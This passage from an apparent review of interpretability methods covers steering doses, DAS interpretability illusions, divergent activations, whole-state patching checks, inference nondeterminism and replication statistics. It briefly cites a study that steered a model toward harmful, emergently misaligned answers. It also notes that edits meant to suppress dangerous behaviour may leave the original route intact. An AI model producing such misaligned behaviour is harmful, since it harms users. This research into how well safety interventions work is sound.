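High doses can also hide a failure. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful behaviour on 313 prompts and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent but only one was harmful. Only 63 answers were coherent at strength 3, and only four at strength 5. A low count can therefore result from steering that is too weak to change the model much or so strong that the model rarely answers coherently.

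Standard tests don't always predict a collapse in coherence. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that declines in knowledge or fluency did not predict losses of coherence. Coherence also collapsed at smaller doses when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it, so a dose that is safe in one direction may be unsafe in the other.

Effective doses are often close to damaging ones. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model's prose between calm and stormy styles, testing eight doses, from 5% to 50% of the typical activation length, in each of 28 layers. Steering the middle layers at moderate to high doses gave the most control over style, but the prose became less coherent as the dose rose.

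One practical answer is to fix the amount of damage and let the dose vary. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds the dose at which each steering method lowers coherence to the same chosen level, then compares how strongly the trait appears there. This makes the comparison fairer, since a method can't win just because someone chose a larger α for it. It also prevents researchers from raising the dose until something happens, a habit Blagg and Workman criticise in biology.

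## Interventions that produce effects the network does not produce itself

If a researcher keeps raising the dose, the text usually becomes incoherent, which gives her some warning. She can also get the result she expects at an ordinary dose by searching for the direction that best produces it. Gradients make this search fast, and because she can intervene along any direction, the search may find one that the network never uses. The intervention then produces the result through a route that the network doesn't use on its own, but the result looks like evidence of how the network normally works.

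### How distributed alignment search chooses a direction

DAS, which learns where in a layer's activations to patch, is open to this error. In its simplest form it learns a single direction d of length 1. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, which produce the activations h_b and h_s at the chosen layer. She then gives the base run the source run's value along d:

h = h_b + (d · Δ)d, where Δ = h_s − h_b

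The part of the activation perpendicular to d keeps its value from the base run. If d encodes the country, swapping in its value from a source sentence about Italy should make the model complete the base sentence about France with "Rome". For a property that takes more than one direction to encode, DAS learns several perpendicular directions and swaps them together.

Training starts from a random d and adjusts it while the model's weights stay fixed. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over many pairs, where p is the probability that the patched model gives to the expected answer. This loss keeps falling as p rises. The researcher then tests d on new pairs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy.

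Testing uses new pairs but measures the same outcome that training optimised. A high score shows that some direction at this site can produce the expected answer, but not that the network normally produces it this way.

### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch along a direction d can change the output as intended even when d does not represent the property being studied. The patch works only if the two inputs differ along d and later layers respond to d. Both conditions can hold because d represents the property, but d can also meet them by combining two unrelated directions, one along which the inputs differ and one that later layers respond to.

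A disconnected direction in a network's activations differs between the inputs, but later layers are unaffected by it. A dormant direction hardly varies on ordinary inputs, but changing it would change the output. A direction halfway between the two differs between inputs because of its disconnected half and affects the output because of its dormant half, so patching along it switches on a dormant pathway.

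Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It stores three activations, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first activation is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Patched from the source run | Resulting activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
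| First activation | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second activation | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third activation | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the first or second activation alone does not change the output, but patching along the direction between them produces exactly the expected answer. This patch works by raising the second activation to 2, although that activation is 0 for every possible input.

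### The experiments in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, then repeats one of the names, and the model has to complete it with the other. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and name mover heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately, sits between these two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the task.

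This MLP layer computes 3,072 activations and compresses them into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space are therefore disconnected from the layer's output, so there are many ways to build a misleading direction.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction in this MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after it. The residual stream is the sum of all the layers' outputs so far, which later layers take as input. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output scores. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

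| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the "connected" part of a direction is the part that the name movers can read. The direction learned there worked almost as well without its disconnected part. The researchers had also calculated, without DAS, the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive, and the learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with it. They concluded that the learned direction was faithful to the network's computation.

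Replacing the MLP layer's activations along just the one direction removed almost half of the model's preference, even though replacing all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened it. The test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences, so overfitting doesn't explain this. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, even though a random layer has learned nothing about names.

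They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. DAS learned directions in MLP layers that, when patched, replaced one stored fact with another, as when a model outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, and patching the whole MLP layer had almost no effect.

This helps explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by slightly editing the weights of one MLP layer, works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, as Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across a range of middle layers, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening on a single direction, and that this intervention almost completely failed without its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

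### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They agree that such directions are common, but argue that a good direction will usually have a disconnected part too, because a network's activations can naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore. If so, a drop in the effect when a researcher removes that part doesn't indicate a mistake.

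They support this with the copying network. Its third activation is the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, yet most of it counts as disconnected. The remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

This figure assumes that the remainder keeps its reduced length, as it does in Wu and colleagues' version of the test. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the line that the remainder lies on, which means rescaling the remainder to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the copying network responds to movement along only one line and the connected part of each direction lies on it. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the faithful direction from the misleading one in this network. It may do better in a real layer, where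 later computation responds to hundreds of dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also find the experimental evidence weak. The patch in the MLP layer made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, on a task where the model is normally right 91.6% of the time. They are used to accuracies of around 85%, and read the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original paper had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so one component that reliably removes nearly half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. This argument seems right for a single MLP layer.

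The comparison with the whole layer is harder to dismiss than the test on disconnected parts. If the layer normally passed on the order of the names, replacing all of its activations should have changed the answer at least as much as replacing one direction. Makelov and colleagues admit that the layer might instead contain two directions that both carry the order of the names but have opposite effects. These effects would cancel when the whole layer is replaced, but not when only one direction is.

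They think this is unlikely. By their argument, every MLP layer between two components that communicate should contain a misleading direction, and it would be surprising if all of those layers had pairs of meaningful signals that cancelled. They also concede that the labels "misleading" and "faithful" in the copying network depend on the choice of axes, because after a suitable rotation the misleading direction takes the place of the faithful one.

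Wu and colleagues would regard a well-documented case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The two groups largely agree about what a network does after such a patch, but disagree about whether an explanation of how the network works should include a response that ordinary inputs never trigger.

### Activations outside the natural range

Other interventions can also give a network activations that its inputs never produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls these activations divergent and shows that they can arise even when every individual value comes from a natural run.

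Suppose a layer has two activations, and the inputs in one class produce points that fill a disc of radius r. Relative to the centre, one input lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). If a researcher copies the first activation from the first input into the second, she gets (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, or 41% further out than any natural point. The paper proves that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes avoid this problem.

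Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on language models. One added the difference between two average activations, one replaced activations with their reconstruction by an SAE, and one was a version of DAS. For each method, they measured the earth mover's distance between natural and altered activations, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. All three distances were larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this does not make the methods, or the conclusions drawn from them, wrong.

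Some divergence is harmless. If a change v to the next layer's input h lies in directions that the layer ignores, then W(h + v) = Wh, where W is that layer's weights, and the change can't affect anything later. Similarly, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, an unusual positive value produced by a patch has no effect on them. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the researcher's claim. A change that leaves the layer's total output the same may still alter the contributions of individual weights, which matters if the claim is about those weights.

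Harmful divergence switches on a hidden pathway, and the paper gives a small worked example. Four activations, h₁ to h₄, feed three units:

- unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network sets negative results to zero and outputs A if the units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural inputs. The researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B inputs.

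| Input | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B2 plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The network now answers A for both B inputs, as the researcher hoped. But for B1, that answer comes entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. If she looked only at the answers, she would think she had found how the network recognises class A.

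One safeguard is to move the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. Grant and colleagues note that B1 then stops producing the answer A, and take this as confirmation that the effect came from divergence. The example is less clear than they suggest, because an average of natural activations can be unnatural too. The nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of A1 and A2, and the network doesn't answer A there because all three units are zero.

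A patch can also have an effect only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the example, a signal from the context can make the network answer C. In natural states the signal must reach at least 1 to do this, but after the patch on B1 it only has to pass 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only with signals below 0.75 would miss the change. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention takes activations from their natural range, and testing it in varied contexts.

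### Keeping patches closer to natural activations

Their proposed remedy changes how DAS trains. For each patch, the researcher collects natural activations from inputs that already have the properties the patch should produce, and averages them to get a target h*. If ĥ is the patched activation, the extra loss is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second favours pointing in the same direction. She adds this to the usual DAS loss with a weight she chooses. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights made the patched activations more natural without reducing the patches' accuracy.

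Grant and colleagues also tested a modified version by itself on a small network with ten artificial classes. The earth mover's distance along the two relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. However, the runs used only three combinations of losses, so other differences between those combinations may explain part of this relationship.

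This is encouraging, but the evidence for better transfer comes from simple networks. The target h* is also an average, so it has the weakness shown in the example above. Grant and colleagues say that smaller divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out, and that they have no general way to identify harmful cases.

### The whole state as a reference

A DAS patch along one direction never moves the activations further than the natural difference between the two inputs, so a limit on dose may not catch a patch that activates a dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the patch's effect with the effect of copying the entire state at the same site. Copying the entire state involves no training, so its effect cannot come from training. The paper calls the learned patch's effect inflated if it is larger than the whole-state effect.

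Inflated effects are common in published work. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate properties in language models, the median score for DAS, which patches only part of the state, is two to three times the score for patching the whole state.

Let z be the logit of the source answer minus the logit of the base answer, and let w be the gradient of z, which measures how strongly z responds to each activation. As before, Δ is the difference between the two runs' activations. If the response is roughly a straight line, then

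- patching the whole state changes z by w · Δ
- patching one direction d changes z by (w · d)(d · Δ)

Now take a complete set of perpendicular directions, d₁ to dₙ. Together they make up the whole difference, Δ = (d₁ · Δ)d₁ + … + (dₙ · Δ)dₙ. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

w · Δ = (w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + … + (w · dₙ)(dₙ · Δ)

The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect is larger than the whole effect exactly when the other parts' effects sum to a negative number. Both statements hold to first order, that is, without accounting for curvature in the response.

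To cover many pairs of inputs, Tanyel and Ayvaz define a matrix

M = sym E[wΔᵀ]

Here wΔᵀ is the table of every entry of w multiplied by every entry of Δ, E averages these tables over the pairs, and sym averages the result with its mirror image across the diagonal. The average effect of a direction is then dᵀMd. The diagonal entries of M add up to the whole-state effect, and its largest eigenvalue is the largest effect that any single direction can have. The network and the inputs fix the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range the learned direction falls.

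Their smallest example has two activations, and only the first differs between the inputs, so Δ = (1, 0). In one version z responds equally to both activations, and in the other it responds only to the second.

| Gradient w | Patch | Change in activations | Effect on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| (1, 1) | Perpendicular direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
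| (0, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Best direction | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | Perpendicular direction | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

With the first gradient, M has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207. Intervening on the best direction has a larger effect than intervening on the whole state because it also changes the second activation, which is the same for both inputs. With the second gradient, the first activation is disconnected and the second is dormant, so the effect of 0.5 has the same form as the one Makelov and colleagues described.

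### How the training objective inflates an effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using 90 tasks, many of them about grammar. They began at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median DAS effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect.

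They then started from the same random directions but trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, by penalising the squared difference. The median result was now 3.0% away from that effect. Changing the objective removed most of the excess, so the network's normal computation couldn't have been the main source of the excess.

The possible excess depends on the angle θ between the average change in the state and the direction to which the output responds. When all the pairs share that direction, the largest ratio of a learned effect to the whole-state effect is

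½(1 + 1/cos θ)

On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which allows a ratio of about 3.3. Most of the change between two inputs is therefore irrelevant to the answer at this point, and a learned direction can use that change.

Inside the six smallest models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites (90%). At 4,300 sites, it changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or in the best combination with one other part of the sentence. The median effect at these 4,300 sites was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, and nine in ten were below 43%. Learned routes that the network barely uses therefore seem to be common but usually weak.

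Many of the learned directions worked by changing the attention from later words to the patched position. Holding attention at its base-run values removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect under the same condition.

Training DAS to match the whole-state effect at each site also brought the learned effects inside the network close to the whole-state effects. This is partly expected, since a method trained to reach a certain number will tend to reach it. The result confirms that the objective controls the size of the effect, but not that the new direction represents the right property. The difference of averages is better evidence because it is not trained on the output, and outside the indirect object task it also came close to the whole-state effect.

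### A check in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the following comparison whenever a researcher reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, also try the site together with one other part of the sentence, and use whichever combination gives the site the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect divided by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
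3. If the learned direction has an effect but the whole state does not, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

In each case, the researcher should also hold attention fixed to see whether the effect depends on it. The comparison takes at most five patched runs for each pair of inputs, which is far less computation than training the direction.

One illustration of the check uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had to judge short statements such as a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished". Effects are scaled so that 1 is the effect of replacing the whole input.

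| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very" in another sentence, layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | none |

The learned effects suggest that "cherished" at layer 10 is more important than "sweet" at layer 8, but the whole-state effects suggest the opposite. Holding attention fixed reduces the learned effect at "cherished" from 0.86 to 0.09.

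The check compares the sizes of effects, so it can't show whether a direction is the right one. In the copying network, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole state and would pass. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated would count as inflated, since it scored 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state. A direction with a larger effect than the whole state is therefore a reason to discount the excess, but not to reject the direction.

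Whole-state patching may also create a combination of states that no input produces, because when a researcher copies the state at one word, the other words keep their states from the base run. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at two words changed the answer about 120% as much as replacing the whole input did. The method also copies everything at a site, so researchers can't use it to identify which property matters. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patches between inputs, so their figures do not apply directly to steering or ablation.

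### Whether medicinal chemistry has an equivalent

Chemists also select molecules by their effects. For example, they can test many compounds on cancer cells and keep the ones that stop growth, without knowing which proteins are involved. They don't treat such a compound as evidence about a particular protein until further experiments have found its target. DAS also selects for an effect, but the researcher names the property and the site before the search begins, which makes it tempting to skip the further experiments.

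The usual way of developing a chemical probe gives some protection against such effects. Chemists select a probe mainly for how well it binds to and acts on its protein, and biologists then use it to ask a different question, such as whether the cell stops dividing. The nearest equivalent in a network is to choose a direction from the activations alone, for example by taking a difference of averages, and only then measure the output. DAS with cross-entropy uses the output both to choose the direction and to measure its effect.

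Molecules can open new pathways too. Lenalidomide, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, binds to the protein cereblon and causes it to mark two other proteins, IKZF1 and IKZF3, for destruction. Cereblon hardly acts on these proteins without the drug. The effect is real and medically useful, but it isn't evidence of what cereblon normally does. This is quite close to a dormant pathway, although chemists have to make and test each molecule, while DAS can adjust thousands of numbers at every step of training.

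Biologists have no counterpart to whole-state patching, because they can't copy the complete state of a protein from one living cell into another. They can partly make up for this by deleting a drug's target and checking whether the drug still works. OTS167, for example, still worked on cells without MELK, its intended target.

### Claims about control and claims about mechanism

An effect outside the natural range can still support a claim about control, which is a claim that the intervention changes the model's behaviour in a certain way. If an engineer wants a model to give a new answer to a factual question, it doesn't matter whether her edit uses the route that produced the old answer. Makelov and colleagues accept this for ROME, since the purpose of editing a fact is to alter the model. The engineer still has to test the edit in varied contexts, because a divergent state may have different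 effects in some of them and the edit may change other behaviour as a side effect.

A claim about mechanism is a claim about how the network normally produces a behaviour, so it needs evidence from ordinary runs. Interventions that put the network in unnatural states can contribute to that evidence. In the earlier example of the interchangeable components A and B, setting only A to 1 showed that the output responds to A, even though no input sets A to 1 without also setting B to 1. A researcher could conclude that A takes part in the normal computation only because she also knew that A copies the input in ordinary runs. For a dormant direction, there is no such evidence from ordinary runs.

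The difference could matter when developers try to remove a dangerous behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the possibility, which they have not tested, that an edit trained to suppress a behaviour might work through a route the network does not normally use and leave the original route in place. If the behaviour became rarer in tests, the developers could not infer that the model had lost the mechanism behind it. The behaviour might return on inputs where the new route has less influence.

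## Exact repetition and what it leaves uncertain

A biologist who treats a dish of cells with a chemical probe can't find out how the same dish would have grown without it, so she compares it with an untreated dish, which held slightly different cells and stood in a different part of the incubator. A researcher studying a neural network can run it on a sentence, run it again on the same sentence with an intervention, and subtract one output from the other. If the margin between "Paris" and "Rome" falls from 4.1 to 1.3 and nothing else changed between the two runs, the intervention reduced the margin by 2.8 on that sentence. The researcher needs no statistics to establish this.

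### How much drug-response assays vary

Biologists have measured how much their results vary when different laboratories run the same experiment. *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019) describes how five research centres tested eight drugs on MCF 10A cells, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. Every centre received a detailed protocol and cells, drugs and growth supplements from the same stocks. The centres' first estimates of a drug's GR50, the concentration at which a measure of growth falls to half its untreated value, differed by up to 200-fold. Variation that large could easily obscure the 30-fold selectivity required of a chemical probe.

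Niepel and colleagues then looked for the causes, most of which were mundane:

- One centre had measured ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, instead of counting living cells. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two methods differed by only 0.03 for the drug neratinib but by 0.61 for etoposide, probably because a drug can change how much ATP a surviving cell contains.
- Another centre's image software counted dead cells as living ones.
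- Cells grew unevenly across the plastic plates, partly because of temperature differences and evaporation.
- The measured effect of neratinib changed greatly over 50 hours, so small differences in timing mattered. The effect of etoposide hardly changed.

Genetic differences between stocks of the cells contributed little, although Niepel and colleagues had expected them to matter. By the end, the standard error for 90% of the GR50 values was within about 2.5-fold across the centres and about 1.5-fold at the centre that led the investigation. Using fresh materials, a newly trained technician there could match results from two years earlier. Niepel and colleagues estimate that this kind of care adds about 20% to the cost of a large study.

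Larger projects have had similar trouble. *Revisiting inconsistency in large pharmacogenomic studies* compares two projects that tested the same 15 drugs on 471 cancer cell lines. Their gene expression measurements agreed well, but their drug response measurements were much less consistent.

### Why identical runs can differ

Networks don't always repeat exactly either. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

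The same request to a language model can get a slightly different result when the server is busy. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes this variation to batch size, the number of requests that a server handles together. The software divides up the work differently for small and large batches, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. Many people instead blame the parallel processors in a graphics chip (GPU), which finish their work in an unpredictable order. The paper argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, because running a language model normally involves no sum whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

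The company gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these routines raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

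The slowdown can be larger in other software. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in tokens processed per second for Llama-3 models in SGLang, a program for serving language models. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixing the arithmetic is not enough, because the programs that schedule requests and store earlier results also affect the order of the sums.

A researcher who runs a model on her own machine can avoid most of this variation without slowing the model down. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested two standard programs without modifying them. Repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size stayed the same. Results were also identical on two GPUs of the same model, and they didn't depend on the content of the other texts in the batch. The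 exceptions came from a few routines for models with weights stored as low-precision integers, where the order of the sums was unpredictable.

Cankaya also found that major updates to the libraries that do the arithmetic changed activations by 1% to 5%. Some of the highest usable steering doses that Ong and colleagues found for Gemma-3-4B were no larger than this. Rounding differences are unlikely to point in the direction of a meaningful feature, but a researcher who records her baseline before an update and steers after it has changed both the library and the steering.

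These small differences affect some prompts much more than others. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each configuration 50 times, using several models and four kinds of processor. Among the ten most probable tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across runs, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Nearly all the large variations were in probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and they grew with batch size.

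The reason is the formula that turns logits into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where z is its logit minus the other token's logit. If rounding raises z by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 becomes only 0.991. Weak interventions also show up most clearly on prompts where the model is undecided, so rounding errors are largest where a researcher is most likely to mistake them for an effect. She can reduce them by using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that 32-bit numbers made the variation nearly negligible.

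### A steering run at zero strength

The code that carries out an intervention can itself alter how a model runs. Cankaya notes, for example, that the usual way of reading activations in one of the two programs is incompatible with one of its optimisations. A researcher can check for such changes by running all her steering code with the strength set to zero. Biologists do something similar when they give some cells the solvent without the drug.

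Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used this check on Llama-3.3-70B. The study gave the model 100 slightly awkward requests, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. On 42 of them, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. These responses came from a hosting company that used its own optimised version of the software. Jalal-Kamali had to run the published weights separately to steer the model, so he needed to know whether the two versions behaved alike.

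Jalal-Kamali computed a direction as a difference of averages over half the requests, then used it to steer the model on the other half. A typical activation at the chosen layer had a length of about 12, so the strongest doses were about as large as the activations.

| Steering strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

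At zero strength the rate was 40%, close to the original 42%, and 48 of the 50 answers received the same label as the hosting company's answer to the same request. A large drift between the two versions is therefore unlikely, at least for this behaviour. Jalal-Kamali also compared the steered runs with the zero-strength run instead of with the hosted answers, so any remaining drift would not affect that comparison.

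The check is fairly coarse, because two answers can get the same label even when the activations behind them differ. The two mismatches are also hard to interpret, because the hosted model chose its words partly at random, while the local one always took the most probable token. The labels were slightly unstable too. A panel of language models assigned them, and when Jalal-Kamali repeated the judging on a sample of answers, 96.3% of the judgments stayed the same.

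### Repeats and replicates

Biologists distinguish between technical and biological replicates. In the study by Niepel and colleagues, technical replicates were repeated measurements made on the same day. Biological replicates used cells that had been grown and transferred to a new dish at least one more time. Technical replicates measure errors in pipetting and counting, while biological replicates also show whether the result holds for another batch of cells.

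Running a deterministic network again on the same prompt is an extreme kind of technical replicate, with no error left to measure. A few repeats can confirm that the set-up is deterministic, but further repeats only reproduce the same result.

Suppose a researcher steers a model on 100 prompts and runs each prompt 50 times. The intervention raises a score by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size.

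| What she counts | Sample size | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 0.20 | −0.19 to 0.59 |
| Runs | 5,000 | 0.028 | 0.14 to 0.26 |

Only the first row is correct. The standard error in the second is too small by a factor of √50, or about seven, which makes an inconclusive result look clear. Biologists make this mistake too, but they have to pay for every extra well, whereas she could run each prompt through a network a million times and make the false interval as narrow as she liked.

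Repeats do add some information if the model chooses its words at random. With n prompts and m runs of each, the standard error is

√(σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm))

where σ_b is the standard deviation between prompts and σ_w the standard deviation between runs of the same prompt. If σ_b is 2 and σ_w is 1, running 100 prompts once gives a standard error of 0.22. Running them 50 times each lowers it only to 0.20, while running 200 different prompts once lowers it to 0.16. So 200 runs on different prompts are worth more than 5,000 runs on the original hundred.

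Even the number of prompts can overstate how varied the sample is. A hundred sentences made by changing the names in one template provide little evidence about sentences with a different structure. Related prompts can also end up in both the training and the test data of a linear probe. Zolfaghari, whose linear probes distinguished models trained on correct and incorrect answers, checked for this by keeping all data about the same question in either the training set or the test set. Performance barely fell, so the problem was minor in that case, but researchers can't know this without such a check.

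### Variation between prompts and datasets

An exact effect on one prompt can be very different on the next. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat the search for a circuit as a problem of estimation. For a connection e, an input x and a corrupted input x′, the effect S(e, x, x′) is the change in the output from patching in the connection's value from x′. The researcher can calculate this exactly. But to decide whether the connection belongs in the circuit, she needs

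μ = E[S(e, x, x′)]

which is the average over every pair of inputs of the relevant kind. She can only estimate it from the pairs in her dataset.

Méloux and colleagues calculated S for every connection in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, and it varied widely between inputs of the same kind. This calculation is too slow for most purposes, so researchers usually approximate it with gradients, but the approximation added more noise. The team also made 100 new versions of each dataset by sampling its examples with replacement, and searched for the circuit again in each one. They repeated the search with reworded prompts, different corruptions and different settings. In GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits.

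Part of the instability comes from the last step of the search, which keeps some connections and discards the rest. Two connections with average effects of 0.51 and 0.49 are almost equally important, but a cut-off of 0.50 keeps only the first, and a slightly different dataset could reverse the choice. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. They measure overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 80 in common, score 80/120, or 0.67.

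Some of the variation between inputs is real, because a component may matter for certain sentences and not for others. Jalal-Kamali's second experiment is a small example. Removing the direction for clarifying questions from every layer reduced the number of requests that led to a clarifying question from 21 of 50 to nine. Of the original 21, 14 switched to an ordinary answer and seven still led to a question. Two requests that had received an answer now led to a question. Even with an average effect this strong, a researcher can't predict what the intervention will do to a particular request.

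The direction also depends on the data used to find it. Jalal-Kamali calculated the direction separately from each half of the requests, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Random directions would have a similarity near zero, so the two versions clearly had something in common, though they were still 35 degrees apart. Another way of fitting the direction predicted the model's behaviour about as well, but its two versions had a similarity of only 0.29. A method that predicts well on new prompts may therefore find a different direction in new data.

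### Variation between seeds and models

Many interpretability methods start from random numbers, which a computer generates from a number called a seed. Using the same seed usually reproduces the result exactly, which is no more informative than running a prompt twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the vectors used to detect them and between the vectors used to write them back.

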